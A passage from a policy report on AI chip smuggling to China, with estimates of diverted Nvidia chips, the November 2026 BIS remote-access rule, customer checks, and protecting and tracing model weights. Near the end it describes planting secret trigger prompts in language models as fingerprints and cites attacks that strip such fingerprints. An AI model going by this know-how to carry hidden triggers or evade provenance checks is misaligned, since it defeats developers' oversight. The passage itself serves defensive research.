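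Many of Megaspeed's chips are supposed to be in Malaysia, where its subsidiary Speedmatrix rents space in data centers. In November 2026 the Malaysian trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether any had left the country, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that they had, while his ministry said that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared". Both statements can be true, because Malaysia did not require export permits until July 2025 and may have little evidence about earlier shipments.

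A complete count should be able to resolve this. Megaspeed said in November that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs. But the company has not disclosed how many it owns, which models they are or what BIS examined in 2025. Without the number of chips bought, outsiders can't tell whether the number found is too low. If the law firm took that number from Megaspeed's own books, it would miss any chip that had disappeared from both the building and the books.

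Nvidia is better placed to supply the number because it has sales records, although chips bought through resellers may be harder to trace. Its own assurances may carry less weight, since senators have already challenged its past claims that it tracked every chip. If Nvidia has counted Megaspeed's chips, it could make the result useful by publishing the number sold, the number found, the dates of the visits and how its staff confirmed that each chip was real. Even then, the count would not show who had been renting the chips.

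### Chips on China Telecom's network

The Israeli security firm Lava looked for chips where they should not be and identified 32 B300s on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware. The United States does not allow sales of this model to China. Lava recognized the chips through Nvidia software that operators install to monitor the health of their servers. Operators sometimes leave this software visible from outside their network, without a password.

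Lava could not determine where the chips were. The software reports a chip's model and condition but not its position, and nobody timed a signed reply from these chips, so the network they were on is the only evidence of their location. That network belongs to a national telephone company and connects many buildings, so it narrows the search much less than a street address would. The network connection is still good evidence that a Chinese state company had access to hardware it could not legally buy.

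How the chips got there is unknown. Nvidia did not deny the finding, but called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. Finding 32 chips can neither support nor refute that claim about total volume. The method also finds only the chips of operators careless enough to leave their monitoring software on the Internet without a password.

### Iraq and the limits of inspecting declared sites

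Inspectors normally visit places that the owner has told them about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear programs into weapons programs. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and failed to detect a secret weapons program. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities. The IAEA later began to plan its inspections around a wider range of information about each country's capabilities.

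The same could happen with chips. BIS could visit every data center on its list, find every chip accounted for and still learn nothing about an unlisted building in China. Inspectors would need other leads to find it, such as customs records, informants, or searches like Lava's.

In one respect, chip inspectors have an easier task than the IAEA had in Iraq, because smugglers cannot make a B300, whereas Iraq could try to make nuclear material that no inspector had recorded. If officials had a complete list of exported chips and their declared sites, a chip running secretly in China would be missing from its declared site, and an inspector could discover that without finding the chip. BIS does not yet have such a list. Inspectors would also need to test whether the chips they were shown were real, because an owner with missing chips would have a strong reason to replace them with replicas.

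## Estimates of how many restricted chips reach China

Nobody can count the missing chips directly because there is no complete list of exported chips. Researchers start from known smuggling and estimate how much more has gone undetected. Their figures range from 56 chips to more than a million, largely because they measure different things.

### Epoch AI's two models

The most detailed estimate is from the research institute Epoch AI. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 *H100-equivalents*, or roughly 466,000 actual chips, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch counts an older A100 as about 0.3 and a newer B200 as about 2.5. It gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

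The researchers built two models and combined the results. The first follows chips out of the legal supply chain, starting from 12 cases in indictments and press reports that add up to about 282,000 equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of that total. Nobody outside the schemes knows how many of those chips reached China, so the researchers use a range of half to all of the Super Micro servers, and none to all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centers. They then reduce the total to allow for false reports and increase it to allow for undetected smuggling.

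Nearly all the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate comes from the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. In a rough calculation, adding up the reported cases, with the midpoint for the two big ones and the others at face value, gives about 190,000 equivalents. Epoch's typical 20 percent discount for inaccurate reporting lowers that to about 150,000. If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, which is Epoch's central assumption, the true total is about 600,000. If 80 percent is detected, the total is 190,000, and if 10 percent is detected, it is 1.5 million. Epoch's full simulation has a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, only slightly wider than the range from changing the detection rate alone.

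Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch's researchers drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). They argue that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, but it is little help in estimating how much is smuggled by people who have never been caught.

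The second model starts from the black market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 for that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own shipments. The median estimate is 700,000 equivalents by the end of 2025, with an even wider range. This model doesn't rely on the detection rate, but sellers may exaggerate what they can supply, and the model could count a chip twice if it passes through two dealers.

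Epoch's best-known finding, that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, is based on the blended median. The suggestion that they could make up most of it holds only for estimates near the top of the range.

### Other estimates and counts

An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). At the median, those chips would supply about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training models.

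Epoch AI's median for 2024, 169,000 chips, supports the CNAS estimate only weakly, because Epoch took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS. An error in those assumptions would affect both estimates. A third estimate, which Epoch cites, is 452,000 equivalents through 2025. It also builds on the CNAS figure for 2024.

The highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Either number would exceed the top of Epoch's range, although Epoch's estimate ends almost a year earlier. The conversion assumes that the GPUs use all the power, so there would be fewer chips if SemiAnalysis included cooling and other equipment in its figure. The firm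 has not disclosed how it converted chips to gigawatts, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

C4ADS, an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, found records of 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS, 2026). It also found records of 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips that the records named.

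The shipment records may be wrong. Some of the expensive shipments were listed with suspiciously round values and no weight, freight or insurance figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The "billions" in that title are Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports, which C4ADS examined for signs of hidden Chinese ownership. That total covers everything the company bought, including chips that may never have left its data centers.

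Procurement records can also lead to overestimates. Chinese military units asked for specific AI chips and other equipment 540 times between 2019 and 2025, but the tenders do not show whether the goods arrived, as The Wire China notes.

Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal larger flows. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case. Epoch says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. Customs services can classify the same goods differently, and some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. The comparison also misses any smuggling in which both countries are given the same false description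 of the goods.

### Nvidia's half of one percent

Nvidia has given a much smaller figure. In an October 2026 statement to Tom's Hardware, it put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", but did not say what this was a percentage of. Nvidia also mentioned "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries" in the statement, so the most likely reading is that it compared the chips in court cases with all the chips it has sold.

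The claim could be true on that reading. Epoch's chip counts for the Super Micro case and Hao Global, the Texas company in Operation Gatekeeper, total about 82,000, or 0.4 percent of 20 million. But Nvidia did not say whether its tens of millions include chips for video games. Including them would lower the percentage without changing how many AI chips went missing.

In dollars, the share depends on which allegations are counted. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites cases involving $160 million in chips and $510 million in diverted servers, which together would be 0.5 percent of $134 billion in sales. If the count instead includes the $160 million in chips and the full $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro scheme, sales would have to be above $530 billion for the share to stay that low.

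A small percentage can still be a large number of chips, since half of one percent of ten million is 50,000. By Epoch's figures, 50,000 B200s would have about a tenth of all the AI computing power that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. A share based on court cases also leaves out smugglers who have not been caught and cases still under investigation.

Nvidia's "drop in the bucket" comparison with China's own computing power is harder to defend. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Because China's output is so small, a quantity of restricted chips that would barely affect Nvidia's sales can matter a great deal to Chinese buyers.

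### The same chips as different percentages

Epoch's median of 660,000 equivalents illustrates how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Compared with | Approximate total (H100-equivalents) | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power worldwide | 20 million | 3% |
| Computing power China can use, including chips it rents abroad | 2.8 million | 24% |
| Computing power physically in China | 1.9 million | 35% |

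The first two totals are from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which takes the worldwide figure from Epoch. The third adds Epoch's median to the roughly 1.2 million equivalents that Epoch's report implies China obtained legally. Depending on the total used, someone can truthfully cite 3 percent to play down smuggling or a third to argue for tougher controls.

Estimates also differ in whether they include rented chips. Epoch leaves them out because they never enter China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) combines them with smuggled chips and concludes that together they are probably almost half of China's AI computing power. This does not contradict Epoch's estimate of a third, because the two estimates count different sets of chips.

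The count must also exclude licensed chips. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with export rules, before the United States restricted them in April 2025. The United States later approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, almost twice Epoch's estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025, though Nvidia and AMD may not have delivered them.

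Converting dollar values to chip counts requires similar care, because smuggled chips sell at a markup. The Financial Times reported that $1 billion worth of these chips entered China in about three months of 2025. Epoch converts this to about 24,000 chips, or $42,000 each, which is about a third more than the price per chip in the Super Micro case.

### How Nvidia's position changed

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He was talking about Grace Blackwell systems, which weigh nearly two tons and which he said would not fit in a pocket or backpack (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip*, 2025). But smugglers use freight companies, which can carry a heavy server as ordinary cargo under a false description.

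Two months later, after the Financial Times report, an Nvidia spokesperson called data centers built from smuggled products "a losing proposition" because Nvidia supports only authorized products, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Newsio (2025). The spokesperson was arguing that smuggling does not pay, not that it does not happen. Yet in November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" to China. In December Nvidia dismissed as "far-fetched" a report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Alleyne (2025) pointed out in *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek* that the report was unverified.

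By October 2026 Nvidia was describing diversion as insignificant, which implied that there was some. When House members questioned Huang in private on 1 December, he said only that he had "seen reports" of smuggling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate that he believed smuggling was happening, and he wrote in his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

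Huang did not retract the earlier denials. When Warren read him his November 2025 statement, he answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had given it no reason to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. That answer concerns one customer, but his original statement was about Nvidia's chips in general. His supporters argue more convincingly that Nvidia may have had no verified evidence because it can't follow every product after the sale, as Reuters reported. If so, its denials were never good evidence that chips were not being diverted. Huang's acknowledgment also included no estimate of how many chips reached China.

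### The leak rate, and whether tracking lowers it

The most useful number for judging location checks is the share of chips sent to other countries that end up in China illegally. None of the main estimates gives it, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves 18 percent for everyone else. If another 3 percent of the total was sent to those other countries but smuggled to China, then they were originally sent 21 percent, and smugglers took about one-seventh of it.

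This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because the two Epoch estimates cover different periods, some smuggled chips left directly from the United States, and the 3 percent could be half as large or more than twice as large. Still, the United States does not need to track chips that stay at home, and the smuggled share of the remaining chips looks several times larger than the worldwide share. Smugglers have very likely moved at least tens of thousands of chips, and probably hundreds of thousands, but the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

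Epoch's estimate is too imprecise to show whether tracking works. For 2025 alone, its median is 280,000 smuggled chips and its range is 110,000 to 751,000. If tracking had cut the true number from 280,000 to 140,000, the result would still fall within that range. The estimate also ends in December 2025, when Nvidia had only just announced Fleet Intelligence.

A longer series of the same estimates would not solve the problem, because tracking should also help investigators detect more of the remaining smuggling. Suppose smugglers move 400,000 chips a year and investigators detect a quarter of them, or 100,000. If tracking then halves smuggling to 200,000 chips and doubles the detection rate to one half, investigators again find 100,000. A researcher who still assumes a detection rate of one quarter would again estimate 400,000, even though smuggling had halved.

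The effect of tracking on smuggling would also be hard to separate from the effects of other changes. BIS's license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries took effect 11 days before Nvidia announced its mandate for foreign neoclouds, so a drop in smuggling in 2027 could be due to either. More licensed sales to China would reduce the incentive to smuggle, and a new ban would increase it.

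Random inspections would provide better evidence. BIS could inspect randomly chosen foreign data centers, some with mandatory tracking and some without, and count the missing chips at each. It could then compare the two groups without guessing how much smuggling goes undetected. BIS would also have to choose at random which sites got tracking first, since companies that volunteer for it are probably more honest than those that refuse. Inspectors could still miss chips that were replaced with replicas or taken before delivery.

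## Rented computing and copied models: access without moving a chip

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company lawfully bought 1,000 Nvidia H100s in 2025 and installed them in Johor. A customer in Shanghai uploads its data, trains a model on the chips for several weeks and downloads the finished weights. The chips reply to a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, and an inspector finds all of them in their racks. Yet the customer has gained most of what it would have by smuggling the chips into China. The main difference is that it depends on a provider that can end the contract and has records of what it sold.

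Until November 2026, companies in Singapore and many other countries could buy these chips without a US license. Reuters reports that this let data center capacity multiply in places where Chinese companies could rent it.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of Johor's data center capacity, according to the figure most often given. The Korea Times attributes this figure to a recent S&P Global report but does not explain how S&P Global measured capacity or whether the total includes buildings still under construction. This second-hand figure is best read as a sign that Chinese companies are the largest group of tenants.

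It also can't be converted into a number of AI chips, because the industry usually measures data center capacity in megawatts of electrical power, and some of that power runs storage and ordinary websites. A lease can also mean either renting finished servers by the hour or renting empty rooms with power and cooling for the tenant's own machines. A Chinese company that brought its own restricted chips to Johor would have needed a US license well before 2026, but one that rented a Malaysian company's chips generally would not.

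Subtracting one estimate of China's computing power from another gives a rough figure for all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes rented chips, and Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.9 million are inside China. The difference is about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips. The two estimates were not designed to be combined this way, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, renting is probably at least as important to Chinese companies as smuggling.

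### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, filed it for public inspection the next day and put it into force on 19 November. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, but it concerns the same chips as the earlier controls.

The rule requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in certain countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS decides applications case by case, and the rule does not ban renting computing power to Chinese companies.

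The threshold is 12 million in aggregate TPP, BIS's measure of arithmetic speed summed across all the chips. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. If a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, as Epoch AI assumes, about 300 B200s would reach the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low. The worldwide rule of January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice that threshold without a license, as a small order.

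Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must check who their customers are, including whether anyone in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. American cloud companies are not exempt from these checks at their foreign data centers, although they are exempt from the separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

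It is less clear which customers the rule covers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day reads the rule more broadly, as covering companies that people in those countries own or control. The difference would matter for a Singaporean company owned by a Chinese citizen with no parent company in between.

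It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers at a data center combined. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, which suggests a combined total. National Law Review writes of access for "a company", which suggests a separate count for each. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s in the same building, their combined 1,000 chips exceed the limit, but no single customer comes close.

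BIS anticipated some ways around the rule. Access through an intermediary counts, so a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by renting through a reseller in Singapore. Access also counts if a permitted customer uses it to train or supply models for a restricted company. BIS adds up the chips in *linked data centers*, meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

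The rule covers exports and later transfers abroad. On a plain reading, it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because nobody has exported them. It also exempts commercial recommender systems if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Under the narrow definition that WilmerHale quotes, such a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, so one that also writes product descriptions would not qualify.

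Data centers that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 clearly covers sending a chip to Malaysia. Whether it covers letting someone in Shanghai use that chip remotely is less clear, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. For this reason, BIS had long advised cloud companies that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity.

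The rule avoids the difficulty by regulating the hardware. If a data center in Johor switches from permitted customers to restricted ones, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, which needs authorization even though the chips have not moved or changed owners. WilmerHale says this appears to expand BIS's authority, and finds it unclear whether the 2018 act supports every part of the rule.

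The strongest evidence for that doubt is that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it restrict access to chips through cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. An agency that asks for a power will find it harder to argue later that it already had it. The request is not conclusive, however, because agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have but expect someone to challenge.

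BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and BIS did already have some power over cloud access. Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote before the rule appeared, accept that cloud access was not directly regulated, but say that BIS could restrict it through conditions on chip licenses or its controls on what Americans may do. In May 2025 BIS had also warned suppliers about data centers that trained models for Chinese companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS considered such training a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use, and that foreign companies risked being added to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

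BIS's legal authority is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data center, knowing that it will serve restricted customers, because the shipment is an export and the law has long allowed BIS to control exports according to their use. Its authority is weakest over chips that a foreign company bought years ago without needing a license. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the specific prohibition that the 90-day licenses would lift. But a data center might apply for one anyway, since losing access to new Nvidia chips could ruin its business even if BIS's legal theory failed in court.

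The rule also addresses past deployments. BIS maintains that an older regulation already required a license if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some of the leasing in Johor was illegal when it took place.

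In WilmerHale's reading, the government was divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

### Checking who the customer is

Rules about customers depend on identifying them reliably. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the seller collect the buyer's registration number, ownership structure, directors, major shareholders, intended use and data center addresses. The seller would check these against US lists of restricted companies and people. Commercial services can automate much of the search by tracing shareholdings through company registers.

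Such a check can reveal that a Singaporean customer belongs to a company in Shenzhen if the registers show it, but not that an owner holds the shares through a friend. An automated service will also miss whatever is absent from its database. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium. The result can also go out of date. Reuters reported that the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in late November 2026, so a seller who had checked the list for Megaspeed a month earlier would have found no match.

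Cloud companies have an advantage here because they deal with their customers continuously. A server builder may never hear from a buyer after delivery, but a provider in Johor can repeat its checks every month and close an account at once if the answers change. However, it has less reason to ask hard questions of a customer that rents a large part of its data center.

An independent auditor can examine whether the seller did its checks properly. The auditor reads a sample of customer files and looks for signs that the seller avoided learning about its customers, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage them from discussing how they would use the chips. A clean audit shows that the seller followed the procedure, but a well-made front company would pass both the seller's checks and the audit.

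The seller might also leave a suspicious customer out of the files. For chip sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS compare the customer reports with export licenses and shipping records, which would expose a buyer who received chips but had no file. This check works less well for rentals because nothing is shipped, and the main records of a customer are bills and access logs that the provider writes itself.

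### Checking what the customer does and how much it uses

Customers can also declare how they plan to use the computing power, and an auditor can compare this with their line of business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips would stand out. The auditor would use company registers, annual reports and financial statements, preferably with local knowledge, since customers can falsify the papers they submit.

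Avellar and Grunewald rate this comparison as low in effectiveness because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would justify heavy use, such as an AI start-up. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing, so a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers could miss them.

Measuring how much a customer used is more promising. In a *compute provisioning audit*, the provider adds up the arithmetic operations each customer could have carried out, using this formula:

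operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

*Utilization* is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. For example, an H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If a customer runs 750 of them for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The auditor checks the provider's figures against its server allocation logs and bills. The total for all customers should also agree with the total chip-hours the provider billed.

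Avellar and Grunewald designed this audit for limits on total use, but the November rule limits how much computing power is available at one time. A customer that rents 1,500 H100s for 45 days performs as many operations as one that rents 750 for 90 days, but only the first clearly exceeds the threshold. To enforce the rule, an auditor needs to know how many chips each customer could use at once, which is easier to establish than total use because it requires no estimate of utilization.

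A customer can still divide its work among providers. Suppose a Chinese company wants 3,000 H100s and rents 600 from each of five unconnected cloud companies. Each provides about 9.6 million TPP, below the threshold, and none can see the other four contracts. Training one large model across five separate clusters would be slow, but the company could easily run a finished model that way or train several smaller ones. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. But the providers are competitors and would have to reveal their largest customers to one another.

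### What a provider can see without reading the work

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without opening the customer's files. It knows the name on the account, who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It can also measure power use, how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. Training a large model usually keeps hundreds of chips busy for days or weeks, and they exchange a lot of data throughout. When a company runs a finished model for the public, activity tends to rise and fall with the time of day.

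These patterns can support or contradict a declaration, but they do not show what a model is for. Training a system that recommends videos and training one that writes code can both produce weeks of steady activity. The provider therefore can't confirm from its measurements that a customer uses the chips exclusively for recommendations, as the exemption requires. It has to rely on the customer's word or examine the software, which many customers would refuse to allow.

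The landlord of a building where tenants install their own servers knows even less, and may see only how much electricity they use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 750 of them need about half a megawatt, not counting cooling or the rest of the server. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could show that a building uses far more power than its declared chips need, but they would not identify the people logging in.

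Nvidia's new tracking requirement does not fill this gap, because a chip's identity and location do not reveal who is renting it. Nvidia has also promised to apply the remote-access rules worldwide, according to The Korea Times, but its compliance will depend on the same customer checks as everyone else's.

### Why a copied model has no location to verify

At the end of the rental, the customer in Shanghai has a file of weights, and the methods for locating chips do not work on files. A chip can prove its identity because it holds a secret key that is meant never to leave it. Weights can't be hidden in the same way, because a computer has to read them to run the model. Anyone who can read them in unprotected form can make an identical copy.

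Copying a model is fast. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send in under 14 minutes. Network logs might show the transfer if the provider kept them and nobody disguised the traffic, but the transfer would leave no physical sign.

An inspector could confirm that a file is the authorized model by computing its *checksum*, a short number derived from every bit of the file. But proving that no other copies exist would require searching every storage device in the world.

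### The control on model weights and its repeal

The United States nevertheless tried to control weights as an export. BIS's January 2025 framework created a new category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the rate in the earlier example, 750 H100s would need almost 11 years to perform that many operations, so the control targeted the largest developers.

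A related provision would also have extended US law to weights produced abroad with American technology, so a model trained on Nvidia chips in Johor could have needed a US license to leave Malaysia. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. The November 2026 rule deleted both the category and the provision on foreign-made weights, as Holland & Knight confirms.

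Nobody enforced the control, so it provides no evidence about whether such a law can work. It would have let prosecutors charge someone who sent weights abroad without permission and given developers a reason to guard the weights, but it would not have provided a way to detect copying.

Chip export rules still give BIS some control over models. The November rule requires a license if rented chips are used to train or supply models for restricted companies, and the January 2026 conditions on H200 sales to China restrict who may receive weights trained on those chips. In both cases, BIS can penalize the supplier or data center, but enforcement still depends on someone noticing where the weights went.

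### Releasing the key only to approved hardware

A developer can keep some control by encrypting the weights and deciding which machines may decrypt them. This relies on *confidential computing*, a feature of some processors that keeps data protected from the machine's own operator while the processor works on it. Nvidia introduced it to its AI chips with the H100. In outline, a protected deployment works as follows:

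1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the data center, keeping the decryption key on its own server.
2. The machine in the data center asks for the key. Its processor and AI chips identify themselves by attestation, and their signed reply also shows whether their protections are switched on.
3. The developer's server compares the reply with a list of approved machines and settings. If everything matches, it encrypts the key so that only the protected part of that machine can read it.
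4. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.

Someone who steals the encrypted file can't use it without the key. The developer can also time the machine's signed reply, as in a location check on a chip, and withhold the key if the machine might be in China. The developer still can't locate copies of the encrypted file, but it can use this check to restrict where they run.

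The restriction works only while every usable copy stays inside the protected system. The developer created the weights in unencrypted form and probably has backups, and an employee or intruder who copies one of those avoids the procedure. The protection also fails if someone extracts an approved chip's signing key, because a computer that imitates the chip could then receive the decryption key and save the weights. The developer can't recall the decryption key after that. It can make machines that follow the procedure request a new key every day, but this doesn't affect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

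Confidential computing also makes it harder to check how rented chips are used. It can hide a customer's work from the data center's operator, just as it can hide a developer's model. The operator could still count chips and hours but could no longer look inside the machine to confirm what the customer declared.

### Recognizing a model after someone has changed it

If a model's weights are stolen, the developer may later find a suspicious model and want to know whether it came from them. A checksum matches only exact copies, so a thief can defeat it by changing a single number. *Fingerprinting* means looking for features that survive such changes.

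A developer can prepare to identify copies of its model by training it to give particular, unlikely answers to a set of secret prompts. It can later try those prompts on a suspected copy. Suppose an unrelated model has a 1 percent chance of giving the expected answer to each of 100 prompts. If those chances are independent, the probability that it gives 10 or more expected answers is less than one in ten million. The developer should deposit the prompts with a third party beforehand, because otherwise it could invent them after studying the suspected copy.

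Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 such fingerprints in an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without degrading its performance. The fingerprints persisted after further training on standard data used to teach models to follow instructions. Having many fingerprints is useful because each test reveals some of the secret prompts, which a thief can then block. A secret prompt that triggers a planted answer is technically the same general type of hidden behavior that buyers of models worry about.

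Another approach needs no preparation. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model's answers agree with those of its alleged parent more often than unrelated models' answers do. In trials on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. Of the models it identified as derived from a given parent, 90 to 95 percent really were.

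Those rates would produce many false matches in a broad search. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 models, of which 100 are derived from a stolen one. If the test finds 85 of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900, there will be 99 false matches, more than half of all the models flagged. Such a test is better suited to checking a model that investigators already have reason to suspect. The models in the study were also far smaller than the most advanced ones.

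Fingerprints survive ordinary further training more easily than deliberate attempts to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues designed attacks that a dishonest company running a stolen model could use against ten recent fingerprinting schemes. The attacks could defeat identification completely while keeping the model useful to customers. The absence of a match is therefore poor evidence that one model doesn't derive from another, although a match can be strong evidence that it does.

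All these tests also require access to the suspect model. If a company in China uses stolen weights only on its internal network, nobody outside can send the model a prompt. A match with a public service would show where the service's model came from, but not where its servers are or how many other copies exist.

### Open release, theft and imitation

What to track depends on how the other party got the model. If its developer published the weights for anyone to download, there is little point in looking for copies, and the 2025 control did not cover published weights. A fingerprint can still show that a company built its product on an open model without acknowledging it or following the license, but that is a matter of credit and contract terms rather than diversion.

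A developer whose model is stolen wants to know that a copy left and who has it. The best chance to detect the theft is during the transfer, when an unexpected terabyte of outgoing data may attract attention. After that, the developer has to wait for the model to appear somewhere it can be tested. A fingerprint can then support a legal case but can't bring the copy back.

A company can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called *distillation*. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent it, because the company needs only the answers, which the developer sells. The new model has its own weights, so comparing them with the original's may show no relationship. Similar answers are ambiguous evidence, because text written by well-known models is now all over the Internet and a developer can train on it without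 intending to copy anyone.

A developer's best evidence that someone has distilled its model is usually in its own account records. Thousands of accounts that send systematic questions day and night, or that are paid for from the same source, look different from ordinary customers. To learn who is behind them, the developer has to trace them through the same kinds of front companies and resellers that can hide the tenant of a data center in Johor.

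## Theory: whether the absence of a back door can be proved

Finding one back door disproves a claim that a chip has none, but failing to find one doesn't prove the claim. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, finds the same asymmetry throughout computer security, where people can observe that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

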